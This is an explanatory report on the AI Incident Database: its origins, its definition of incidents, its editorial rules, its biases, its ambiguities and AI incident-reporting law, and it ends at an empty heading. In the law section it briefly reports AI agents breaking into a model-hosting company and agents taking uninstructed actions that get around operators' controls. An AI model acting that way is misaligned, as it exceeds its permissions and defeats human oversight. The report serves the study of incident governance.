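# How the AI Incident Database's maintainers defend it as evidence for policy

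## What is the AI Incident Database, and why do its maintainers say policy needs it?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a free public catalogue of events in which AI systems allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or came close to doing so. Its entries include wrongful arrests after mistaken facial recognition matches, robotaxi collisions, and investment scams that use faked video of public figures. Anyone may submit a news story, court filing or other public document. Human editors review each submission and decide where it belongs in the catalogue.

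The Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit, maintains the AI Incident Database. Sean McGregor, the machine-learning researcher who started the database, is the non-profit's executive director, and Daniel Atherton is its lead editor. Anyone can contribute, but the database depends heavily on Atherton. Its About page credits him with 902 newly contributed incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous contributors.

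McGregor first offered the database to people who build and sell AI. The maintainers now also present it as evidence for policy, arguing that companies and governments have shared very little of what they know about AI failures.

### From a spreadsheet to a non-profit

McGregor began the work in late 2018. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), McGregor (2026) described the starting point as "a humble spreadsheet" and explained the choice of the word "incident". "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" left out intentional harms. "Vulnerability" and "hazard" did not describe events, and "crash" or "catastrophe" was too specific.

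Several other people were keeping informal lists of AI failures at the time, and many of them gave their lists to the new database. The Partnership on AI, which is funded by technology companies that share its board with civil society groups, sponsored the project and opened it to the public in November 2020. Its launch announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*, invited readers to submit incidents and contribute code. The Responsible AI Collaborative took over the project in 2022. Schwartz (2022), in *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting*, called it "the new non-profit" behind the database and reported that it had reached full staffing that July, with people in California, Rhode Island, Uruguay and Vietnam.

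The catalogue has grown steadily. McGregor (2021) counted more than 1,000 reports in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the paper that introduced the database to researchers. By September 2024 it held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). In a NIST talk on May 14, 2026, McGregor put the number of reports at 6,173. In September 2026 the highest incident number on the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was 1697. This identifier only roughly indicates the number of incidents, since editors retire numbers when they merge duplicate records.

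### Incidents and reports

The database keeps two kinds of record, reports and incidents, and readers need to know the difference to understand its figures. A report is a source document, such as a newspaper article. An incident is the editors' short account of one event, with a number, a title and one or more reports attached. A second article about the same event adds a report but not a new incident.

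*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system played a part. In a near harm event, the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but something outside the system prevented it.

The word "alleged" is a later addition. McGregor's 2021 definition required that AI had "caused, or very nearly caused" harm in the real world. Lam (2022), writing with McGregor and Kevin Paeth, used "a harm or near harm event". On its face, the 2021 wording committed the editors to a finding about cause. The present wording requires only that somebody has publicly claimed that harm occurred and that the editors judge AI was involved in the way described. Atherton and McGregor state that the database does not independently adjudicate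 every factual claim, so for a policymaker an entry is a documented allegation, even if its sources support it well.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and adopted a working definition that covers both actual harm and near misses.

McGregor used incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, to explain why the database keeps many reports for one incident instead of relying on one good source. Incident 3 had 18 reports at the time.

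- People disagreed about how far technology and how far human factors had contributed to the crashes. Several reports preserve several views of a disputed event.
- The number and type of publications serve as a rough measure of public interest.
- Different writers use different words, so a larger set of texts makes it likelier that a search will find the incident.

McGregor said that heavily reported incidents are typically "more damaging, more sensational, or both". A count of articles cannot show which, so it should be interpreted carefully as a measure of interest.

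### The argument of 2021

McGregor's case starts with other industries, such as commercial aviation, which records accidents and close calls in shared databases, studies them, and changes equipment and training in response. McGregor credits this record-keeping with much of the reason flying has become very safe. AI developers had no similar record of what had already gone wrong for others, and even well-intentioned developers fail to foresee what can go wrong once a system is in use. As a result, McGregor argued, companies repeat each other's mistakes. A searchable archive would let them check what could go wrong with a given kind of system before it is deployed.

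The weakest part of the argument is the claim that failures repeat for lack of a record. The paper describes individual failures well, but it gives no example of a company repeating a known mistake for that reason. The aviation evidence is also weaker than it looks. The paper gives an 81-fold fall in deaths since 1970, adjusted for passenger miles, while the Partnership on AI announcement gives an eightfold fall and mentions no adjustment. Both falls are large, but neither figure separates the effect of incident databases from that of better aircraft or stricter rules.

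The other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, which gives each publicly disclosed software weakness a standard number. It held 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote. The list is useful largely because security teams in any industry can use its numbers to refer to the same weakness without confusion, and other organisations can build severity scores and research on them. McGregor wanted AI incidents to have citable numbers like these, along with the full-text search that the aviation database offered.

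The paper named four groups of users and gave each an example:

- **Product managers** set requirements for new products. One who is planning a recommendation system for children could find incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos, and add requirements for content moderation.
- **Risk officers** look after a firm's legal, financial and reputational exposure. A search for "translate" would turn up a "good morning" post that software rendered as "attack them", after which police arrested its author. The officer might then insist on a clear label for machine translations.
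- **Engineers** could learn from incident 36, in which a system in China shamed a woman for jaywalking after it recognised her picture on the side of a bus. A team working on self-driving cars should test for such images.
- **Researchers** could cite incidents and study them in groups. A search for "policing" returned 14.

The list does not include policymakers, but McGregor remarks that a linkable record helps its users persuade others to act, because nobody can then "proceed in ignorance of harms". That reasoning applies equally to legislators and product teams.

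### How the case came to include policy

The extension to policy was gradual. The database's About page now lists public policy researchers among its users. The Digital Safety Research Institute's 2024 announcement, *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*, named policymakers alongside developers and researchers. By 2026 McGregor was advising governments directly and addressing them in print.

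The largest claim of influence is in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, a post of June 23, 2026. McGregor (2026) wrote that the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, built its common reporting framework for AI incidents on foundations the maintainers "helped lay". He added that this framework set off work on incident standards at ETSI and ISO, two standards bodies. Some influence is plausible, since McGregor and Heather Frase, a board member of the Collaborative, both belong to the OECD's network of AI experts. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists the AIID, in language that partly repeats the database's own About page. The listing shows that the OECD regards the database as a relevant tool, but the claim that the framework built on the maintainers' work rests on McGregor's account.

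### How far the aviation comparison carries

Aviation records and AIID records draw on very different sources. The US National Transportation Safety Board's database indexes the aircraft, weather, phase of flight and severity of each event, and later includes the final report by expert investigators with access to flight data. The AIID's editors work from documents that other people chose to publish, and cannot inspect a company's logs or compel an engineer to answer questions.

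The Boeing case shows how the AIID differs from a crash investigation. Investigators try to establish what the software and the crew did, while the AIID collects conflicting published accounts without resolving them. This helps readers understand what the dispute is about, but it cannot replace an investigation.

McGregor acknowledged another difference from the start: aviation has a well-defined setting, whereas people can apply AI to almost anything. The database therefore had to accommodate kinds of failure that nobody had foreseen. Its criteria page also acknowledges that AI lacks aviation's clear definitions, so editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules.

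In the June 2026 post, McGregor attributes aviation's success to a "blameless safety culture", in which people report failures because they trust that the purpose is to prevent the next one. But much of the AIID comes from journalists, prosecutors and litigants. Its incident titles often name the company concerned, which usually has not volunteered the information.

So the comparison supports the idea that an industry should record its failures, but it doesn't give the AIID's individual entries the authority of an accident investigation. The CVE list is a closer parallel, since both assign stable numbers to scattered public information. But engineers can often check a software weakness by reproducing it, while an incident is a past event that outsiders know only through accounts of it.

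### Why companies and governments have shared so little

The maintainers meant to supplement public documents with incidents collected and shared by a network of companies and governments, which is why McGregor chose the name "Collaborative". Eight years later, McGregor conceded that the network "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

Liability discourages companies from recording harms. A person who sues for damages must show harm, and a court can order the company to hand over its internal records of harms. McGregor pointed to a trial in March 2026 in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar suits waiting on the outcome. The companies that best understand a failure therefore have the strongest reason not to write it down. Many do collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports,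 which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

Governments face a similar problem for political reasons. They already gather data on air accidents, adverse drug reactions and dangerous consumer products. But data on AI harms could increase the liabilities of powerful companies, which can be expected to resist its collection. Data on security weaknesses is easier to collect because firms also want protection from attackers.

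McGregor therefore advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' legal exposure. Governments, McGregor advises, should begin with AI security incidents, explicitly label the data as security incidents, and broaden the collection once they have the capacity. In the NIST talk, McGregor added that governments have their own reasons to record accidents and malfunctions because they are large users of AI.

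This advice is realistic, but it gives up a good deal. Lessons that a company's legal department keeps private don't help its competitors, and the original problem was that competitors didn't know about them. A security-first collection would also miss much of what the AIID contains. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 by broad theme and placed 11 under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The themes are editorial groupings, and the security share could be larger on McGregor's view that misuse of a hosted model counts as a security incident when the model was supposed to refuse. Even on that view, the collection would exclude a wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match.

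### What the law requires as of December 2026

Reporting duties now exist, but they are narrow. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under a separate duty with a later timetable, providers of high-risk systems must report to national authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose systems) to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents, as The Paypers reported in November 2026 in *New York RAISE Act*.

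A recent case shows how high the thresholds are. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

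US federal policy has so far relied on voluntary reporting. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), introduced as H.R. 9333 on June 18, 2026, would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. Its sponsors cite NIST's existing database of software vulnerabilities as the model (Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*).

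McGregor welcomed the bill as a path to federal incident reporting. The House Science Committee's substitute text of June 20, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), is more cautious. It provides for a national database of flaws, meaning conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a safety or security policy, whether or not harm follows. For incidents, NIST would only convene interested parties, agree on definitions and assess whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth the cost. NIST would report to Congress within three years.

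*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that, as of mid-September, none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer, including this one, had reached a vote of the full House. Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the current session ends in early January 2027.

The executive branch moved faster. In October, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices, which Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The practices cover cases, including near misses, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions during training or evaluation that get around its operator's controls. A White House task force also said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it began designing a disclosure process. Hoefer shares McGregor's concern that a candid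 report on what failed and when engineers knew about it is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher.

Much of what is known about AI incidents therefore still comes from public documents. GovAI found that the public learned of even the most serious recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. The state laws on frontier models provide almost no information about lesser harms. In Incident 1695, from September 2026, an AI transcription tool added a false claim of illegal drug use to an Australian patient's medical record. The case entered the AIID through an Australian broadcaster's story, and no rule written for catastrophic failures would bring it to a regulator's attention. Wider mandatory reporting would narrow the gap, but editors would still have to make hard judgments about what counts as one incident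 and what part the AI played.

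## How does a submitted news story become an incident record?

Submitters enter a news story's web address, title, author, date and full text in a form on the database's website. An editor then decides whether to accept the story and whether to create a new incident record for it.

Atherton and McGregor published the current rules on October 1, 2026, in the second version of the editorial guide. They describe the rules as defaults that editors may set aside when applying them strictly would make a record less accurate, less clear or less fair. One of their examples, a local news report about a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance, can be used to trace a submission from start to finish.

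### From the form to the inclusion decision

The editor first makes sure that the database holds a faithful copy of the source. They remove advertising and menus but must not paraphrase or tidy the story.

The editor next searches for an existing record of the incident. For the robotaxi, the editor would look up the company, the vehicle, the city and any distinctive phrases in the story. In 2021 McGregor expected the submission form to take over some of this matching as the database grew. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) found that matching still depended on manual work by experts, and proposed software that ranks existing incidents by how closely their text resembles the new report. Version 2 still instructs editors to do the search themselves.

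If the search finds nothing, the editor works through five questions:

1. Is there a specific event? A general risk, trend or criticism is not enough.
2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact model may remain unknown.
3. Did the AI system help to produce the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source adequately support the essential facts?

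The robotaxi story should pass. Atherton and McGregor ordinarily treat interference with an emergency response as an incident.

To judge the AI system's role, editors apply a "but-for" test. They ask whether this specific harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the system. If not, the system passes. The robotaxi passes if the ambulance would otherwise have had a clear road. The system need not be the only or main cause, and passing the test does not establish legal fault or a technical defect. Deliberate misuse also passes, so a deepfake used in a scam counts even if the software that made it worked as designed.

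The test excludes stories in which AI is only part of the background. For example, if a company collects employee data to train an AI system and then exposes the data through weak access controls, the story is excluded because AI did not cause the leak.

### Where editors draw the line

The harm does not have to be severe. An unjustified account suspension or a court filing that a lawyer later had to correct can qualify. Most of the difficult cases depend on whether an AI error had consequences outside the system, as these pairs from the guide show.

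| Normally an incident | Normally not an incident |
|---|---|
| A lawyer files a brief containing a citation that AI invented | Someone catches the invented citation in a private draft |
| A worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously | The robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down |
| A chatbot outage interrupts emergency care | Thousands of users report that a chatbot is unavailable |

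The AI makes the same mistake in both legal cases, but only the filed brief burdens a court and the other parties. The database therefore records errors that affected somebody and does not measure how often AI systems make them. It also leaves out most events in which a built-in safeguard worked, although safety engineers could learn from those too.

### Writing the record

Once a story qualifies, the editor chooses a baseline source, the document that first establishes the record, which need not be the earliest one published. Atherton and McGregor prefer a primary public document, such as a court filing or regulator's notice, if ordinary readers can obtain and understand it. Their next choice is independent reporting with clear sourcing. A social media post is acceptable when it is the only direct evidence and the editor can preserve or corroborate it. Between sources of similar quality,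 editors choose the earliest one without a paywall.

The editor then writes a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters, covering what happened, how AI was involved, who was harmed and any important immediate response. Separate fields list the system, its developer, its deployer and the harmed parties. The entry should make sense to a reader who has never seen the news story.

Incidents now have titles, unlike in the original design. In 2021 McGregor deliberately left them untitled because accounts of an event change over time and because companies and non-profits would struggle to agree on a title. Titles make the catalogue far easier to browse, but they also give the editors more influence, since many readers will see the title and never open the sources.

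Before publishing, the editor goes through a twelve-item checklist, which includes whether the event is new to the database, whether the date has support and whether the wording goes beyond the sources. The editor also rereads the title and description against the baseline source. Atherton and McGregor send unclear cases to editorial review but do not require a second editor to approve every record.

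### One event, many reports

If a regulator later investigates the blocked ambulance, the regulator's notice joins the existing record as another report or as a response to the incident. A second newspaper article and a lawsuit over the same obstruction would go there too, and the database would then hold four documents about one incident. If another robotaxi blocked another ambulance the following week, that would be a separate event.

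The database treats reports as evidence for an incident, so a long court case does not look like a series of new harms. An article that describes several harms may also support several incidents.

Other researchers have adopted the rule. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with corporate disclosures, assigns later investigations, lawsuits, fines and recalls to the original incident. Its instructions for sorting records also call for keeping two records separate when in doubt. This may leave a duplicate, but it avoids losing an incident through a mistaken merger.

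### Issues and variants

Two years after the launch, the editors had a backlog of reports that described risks but no harmful event. In a December 2022 blog post, McGregor and colleagues gave examples, including a story about a Chinese "AI prosecutor" and research showing that small changes to street signs could fool image recognition software.

Facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians was a harder case. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) wrote in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that the database had received at least nine reports about it. The editors held them back until somebody documented a misidentification. They recognised the view that the system's existence alone affected Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But human guards might impose the same harms without the software, in which case the reports would fail the but-for test.

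The maintainers added a second category, the issue, for alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. Issue reports are searchable but have no incident number, so they are not counted as incidents. The new category gave editors a place to file these reports but did not settle what counts as harm. Version 2 lists interference with civil liberties as a harm, so an editor might now decide the checkpoint case differently.

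The same paper introduced variants to deal with repeated events. If the checkpoint system misidentified hundreds of people, a full record for each would overwhelm the editors. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. In the 2022 design, it has the original incident's number plus a suffix, so people can still cite it.

Version 2 keeps the three conditions. If an event doesn't meet all three, editors can create a new incident and link it to the earlier one as related. They may also create a new incident when recording the event as a variant would hide important differences in the people, places or official responses.

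Editors' discretion affects the incident count. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database's home page listed incidents 1690 and 1697 separately. Both concern US police officers who reportedly used Flock Safety licence-plate readers to track partners or former partners. The officers worked in different states, so separate records are easy to defend, but an editor more inclined to use variants could have recorded a single incident.

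### Allegations, admissions and findings

Editors do not adjudicate the allegations they record, so they use wording to show how firmly the sources establish each one:

- For a source's allegation or a pending lawsuit, they write "allegedly" or "reportedly".
- When a company admits an event, they state the event as fact and remain cautious about any cause or harm still in dispute.
- When a court or regulator formally finds a violation, they state the finding directly and name the court or regulator if that helps.
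- When a company settles without admitting wrongdoing, the wrongdoing remains "alleged".

If the robotaxi company admitted that its car had blocked the ambulance but denied that the delay hurt the patient, the title could state the blockage as fact, while the description would still attribute the claim of injury to its source.

Some incident titles written shortly before Version 2 are worded inconsistently. On the home page, the title of incident 1697 includes "Reportedly", although the prosecutor had announced that a former officer pleaded guilty to misusing police databases. The title of incident 1690 omits the word, although the story beneath it describes an arrest. Both choices may be justified, because the guilty plea may not have covered the Flock system specifically and other sources may support the unqualified title of 1690. Still, policymakers should not judge the evidence by whether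 a title includes "Reportedly".

Later reporting sometimes undermines the claim that AI was involved, for example when a forensic report turns out to be forged. In such cases, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to pause work on the submission or revise the record to reflect the doubt. If no evidence of AI involvement remains, editors may reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection.

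Smaller developments are easier to miss because editors rewrite a description only when new information changes the essential event, the harm or the AI's role, and notes about later events are optional. A lawsuit's dismissal might therefore appear only in an attached report, or nowhere if nobody submits one. Anyone citing an incident in a policy paper should read its reports and search for later news.

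### How far "crowdsourced" describes the work

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* credited 96 named submitters with supplying more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 web domains by 2024. Most submissions are news articles, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which McGregor co-wrote. The rest include academic papers, legal filings and social media posts.

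The work is much more concentrated. The AI Incident Database's *About* page credits Atherton with 3,336 reports, roughly half of the 6,173 that McGregor counted in May 2026, although the two figures come from different dates. Anonymous contributors supplied 934 in total. Khoa Lam, a former editor, is the next named contributor, with 417.

The editorial team has also shrunk. In *Editor's Story*, Atherton, Lam and colleagues (2023) profiled four editors, two staff and two volunteers, and invited prolific submitters to join them. By mid-2026 the *About* page listed two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor. In the credits to his NIST talk, McGregor named only Atherton as the editing team.

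The database is "crowdsourced" in the sense that the public may contribute, but one experienced editor does most of the work. That editor probably applies the rules more consistently than a large group of volunteers would. But the same person finds many of the stories and is the main person deciding whether they qualify, which leaves little independent checking. McGregor hoped in 2021 that the database would grow from a small team's product into something its community owned, but the editing has not moved in that direction.

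### Editorial bias and the missing test of agreement

Atherton and McGregor list five biases that can affect editors, each with a control:

- Automation bias is trusting an AI summary or automatically fetched text. Editors should open the source and check every important field.
- Confirmation bias is accepting a weak allegation because it fits what the editor already believes about a company or country. Editors should ask what would change their minds and look for contrary reporting.
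- Cultural bias is applying one country's assumptions about privacy, speech or harm everywhere. Editors should use local reporting.
- Availability bias is favouring famous, English-language or easily searchable cases. Editors should search local outlets and other languages where they can.
- Hindsight bias is treating a risk as obvious because a recall or verdict came later. Editors should record what people knew at each stage.

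These are sensible controls, but most rely on editors to notice their own mistakes, and confirmation bias is especially hard to detect alone. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warned that manual review depends on the reviewers' biases and abilities, and noted that three of the incidents it cited might not qualify under some definitions. It recommended regular audits of incident databases, including checks that recorded incidents meet the stated criteria. Version 2 provides for audits, but its priorities are matters such as inconsistent names, weak dates and overconfident titles, not wrongly included incidents.

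No published study appears to measure how often AIID editors agree on what to include. The 2024 paper discusses disagreement over labels for incidents already in the database. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, part of a tracker built on AIID reports, is also about labels. Its developers found that their AI classifier matched expert consensus about as well as two experts matched each other.

*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents in the news, provides the closest evidence on inclusion. Its developers combined 9,561 news reports from the AIID and AIAAIC, a similar public repository, and kept the 6,124 (64%) that met their own test for describing a specific event. The editors may still have been right to include the rest, because their criteria were different and a background article can legitimately support an incident record. A direct test would be to give several people the same sample of submissions,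 including rejected ones, and compare their decisions.

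## Which ambiguities do the editors admit, and how do they answer them?

In September 2024 Kevin Paeth, Atherton, Nikiforos Pittaras, Heather Frase and McGregor posted *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, which describes where their own methods run into trouble. AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, published it in 2025. The authors searched the database's 750-plus incidents for cases that strained the editing rules and grouped them into four problems: unclear timing, repeated similar events, harm spread across society, and facts that editors cannot establish. They also examined how two taxonomies, sets of labels that researchers apply to incidents, handle such cases.

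A review of this kind can show that a problem exists and what it looks like in practice, but not how common it is, because the authors picked difficult cases instead of drawing a sample. They call their grouping tentative, and several cases fit more than one heading. They were also reviewing their own work, since Pittaras and McGregor designed one of the taxonomies and Frase helped design the other. That makes their admissions credible, but an outside team might have found different faults.

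### Unclear timing

The main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Many families fell into serious financial difficulty, many children went into foster care, and the government resigned in January 2021. Paeth and colleagues could not tell when the faulty component entered the decision process or when the harm ended. They also saw a case for treating each family's experience as a separate incident.

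In 2021 McGregor listed the incident date and the incident number among the "objective facts" recorded for every report. The Dutch case shows that both can depend on an editor's judgement.

Version 2 of the editorial guide gives editors an order of preference for the date:

1. The day the harmful event occurred.
2. The day harm first occurred, if the episode was ongoing.
3. The earliest identifiable event in a connected series.
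4. The date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation.
5. The first public report of harm.
6. The publication date of the baseline source, as a last resort.

This makes editors' choices more consistent, but it doesn't correct old records. The scandal's live page, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 101*, gives the date as September 1, 2018. One attached article describes a mother who received a repayment demand in 2012, and another dates the wrongful accusations from 2013. Under the current order, either year would be a better choice than 2018. The existing date may reflect publicity, since Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) dates public awareness of the scandal to 2018.

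The 2012 demand counts only if the algorithm helped to produce it, so before choosing between 2012 and 2013, an editor has to form a view on the cause as well as find the oldest document.

The page shows a single date and doesn't indicate how certain it is. A chart of incidents by year would put the harm in 2018, although it began at least five years earlier. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) discuss the simple improvement of having reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

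### Repeated events

One AI system can harm many people in nearly the same way. Some repeated failures are easy to tell apart. The AIID has one record for a Tesla that braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pile-up, and another for Tesla's Autopilot mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. The crashes in Incident 711, which covers a US regulator's investigation into Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, are harder to tell apart. Paeth and colleagues note that such reports often lack the technical details needed to distinguish one crash from another.

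Translation software can repeat a gender-biased or offensive translation for any number of users. Chatbots can quickly produce more events than anyone could manage. If a chatbot had 10 million monthly users and seriously misled one in 10,000 of them, it would produce 1,000 events a month, while the AIID had issued only about 1,700 incident numbers in total by September 2026. In his NIST talk, McGregor said of AI misuse that "we are approaching an infinity".

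The maintainers' main answer is the variant, a lighter record for a repeat of a known incident. Variants suit a mistranslation that anybody can reproduce better than they suit the Tesla crashes. An editor has to know that two crashes had similar causes before recording one as a variant of the other, and the ambiguity arose because those details were missing. Atherton and McGregor advise linking two events as "related" if the system behind either is unknown. The website also accepts variants that no outside source has reported, which makes them quick to collect but leaves policymakers with less evidence to check.

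Disinformation campaigns raise a similar difficulty. The AIID has a record for Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine, and another for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Version 2 allows separate records for a whole campaign and a notable event within it, and the same article may support both. This helps readers find the individual event, but anyone who adds up the records could count the same harm twice.

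Paeth and colleagues also see a role for specialist databases, such as one for political deepfakes, where editors can apply expertise in one kind of event. That would spread the work, but users would have to reconcile the databases' different rules for counting incidents.

### Harm spread across society

Incident 348 concerns YouTube's recommendations around the 2020 US presidential election. Researchers had participants follow a sequence of recommended videos and recorded what YouTube suggested. Participants more sceptical of the election's legitimacy received an average of 12 recommendations for videos about election fraud, compared with four for less sceptical participants, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *YouTube More Likely to Direct Election Fraud Videos to Users Already Skeptical*.

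Paeth and colleagues were unsure whether these recommendations directly harmed the people who received them, but they saw a considerable danger to society if polarising political debate counts as a harm. They wrote that the AIID's editors take the broader view in such cases and record an incident, although these incidents are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

In Version 2, which is stricter, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a study as an issue if it reports a pattern or statistical disparity without identifiable events. On a plain reading, Incident 348 should now be an issue, because its main evidence is a difference between group averages. But it could reasonably remain an incident, because the researchers observed real recommendations from a particular system, and Version 2 counts damage to people's ability to know and verify things as harm.

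The AI Incident Database's live page for *Incident 348* still lists the case as an incident. It names sceptical YouTube users as the harmed party, although the 2024 paper had left open whether they were harmed at all. Its three attached reports (a journal article, the research centre's page about it and a news story) all concern the same research, so a reader who took them for independent sources would overestimate the evidence.

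The stricter rule should make incidents easier to compare, but a system that slightly affects millions of people may never count as an incident, even though one that wrongly accuses a single family can. Policymakers concerned with elections or public debate should therefore search the issues as well.

### Facts that editors cannot establish

Paeth and colleagues distinguish unavailable facts from unattainable ones. A company may know which software version was running and how many people it affected but publish neither, which leaves those facts unavailable to the editors. If nobody kept the relevant logs, or somebody destroyed them, the facts may be unattainable for everyone.

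It can also be impossible to know whether the harm would have happened without the AI, because nobody can rerun events with the system removed. In the Dutch case, Amnesty International described harsh rules, rigid interpretations of the law and officials' failure to act on warnings, as well as the algorithm. Some families might have been accused even without it, but it is hard to say how many.

To apply their but-for test, the editors judge only what would probably have happened without the algorithm. That is enough to decide whether to create a record, but a legislator who wants to know how much harm a ban would have prevented needs an estimate that the record doesn't contain.

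In 2024 the editors acknowledged that their core editing method did not explicitly address this kind of uncertainty, and they left it to the taxonomies and to people using the data. Version 2 adds standard notes for editors, including one for cases where a single source attributes the event to AI and nobody has publicly identified the model.

However, the instructions for these notes are inconsistent. Atherton and McGregor say that editors should not treat notes as mandatory, but in their final checklist they tell editors to briefly record any uncertainty about the date or classification. Readers therefore cannot assume that an editor was confident just because there is no note.

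### What the taxonomies add

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, introduced a framework for classifying AI harms in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023). The framework separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. The version for the AIID also separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. By 2024, annotators had applied this version to 214 incidents.

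CSET's team repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and procedures to make annotators more consistent, and added questions about the setting in which the harm occurred. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced disagreement but did not remove it, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. Intangible harm was especially difficult to annotate because annotators often couldn't tell whether it had definitely happened or only might have. The paper gives no rate of agreement, so readers can't tell how much disagreement remained.

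The other taxonomy covers the goals, methods and failures of AI systems, and annotators had applied it to 188 incidents by 2024. Pittaras and McGregor designed it to help experts infer technical causes from news stories that seldom explain them (*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, 2022). Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential".

Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the method with Incident 72, the mistranslated "good morning" post that led to an arrest. The annotation proceeds as follows, with plausible labels from the taxonomy filled in for the technology and the cause:

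1. The annotator finds passages showing that the system's goal was translation. The reports say so directly, so the label "Translation" is known.
2. The annotator looks up earlier translation incidents and the technologies assigned to them.
3. With help from people who understand translation software, the annotator infers how the system worked. "Transformer", a type of neural network common in language software, would be a potential label if no report described the system's design.
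4. The annotator looks up incidents involving the same technology and infers why the system failed. "Limited Dataset", meaning too little suitable training data, might be another potential label.
5. For each label, the annotator attaches the relevant passages and explains the reasoning.

Marking some labels as "potential" lets a reader see which parts of the explanation come from the reports and which are expert guesses. In the first batch of 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were potential, so a reader who ignored the distinction would mistake guesses for established facts about half the time.

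AI Incident Database's *GMF* page also uses "known" for causes that are less than certain. It defines a known cause as one that "almost certainly" contributed to the failure, and a potential cause as one that "probably" did. Both are annotators' judgements, and the choice between them can change a count considerably. For example, the page lists 39 incidents with distributional bias as a known technical failure and 25 with it as a potential one.

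The method also risks circular reasoning, because annotators use labels from earlier incidents when labeling new ones. If they guessed wrongly about the first few translation systems, they could repeat the mistake and then see the repetition as a pattern. A later reviewer can catch such errors by checking the explanations attached to the labels, but the method depends on someone doing that review.

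Deliberate misuse, such as a scammer's deepfake, can fall outside the taxonomy altogether, because there may be no technical failure to label.

### The argument that uncertainty is unavoidable

Paeth and colleagues argue that uncertainty should not deter anyone from recording incidents. Companies know more than outsiders, but customers may modify a system or connect it to other software, and the company's logs may be incomplete or corrupted. Even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. They add that similar uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity.

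The editors are right that a record with missing facts can still be useful. The date of the Dutch record is doubtful, but the record documents how a fraud-detection system can contribute to false accusations on a large scale.

But the argument applies best to facts that nobody can obtain. Companies and agencies hold much of the information the AIID lacks, and an investigator with legal powers could demand it. Aviation investigators have such evidence, so the uncertainty that remains in aviation doesn't show that the AIID's level of uncertainty is acceptable.

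How much ambiguity is acceptable also depends on how somebody uses the data. An official listing risks for a benefits agency to check doesn't need the exact date of the Dutch scandal, but an official claiming that algorithmic harm rose sharply in 2018 does. To support claims about trends, the maintainers would need to measure how often their dates and classifications are wrong.

### What outside critics want

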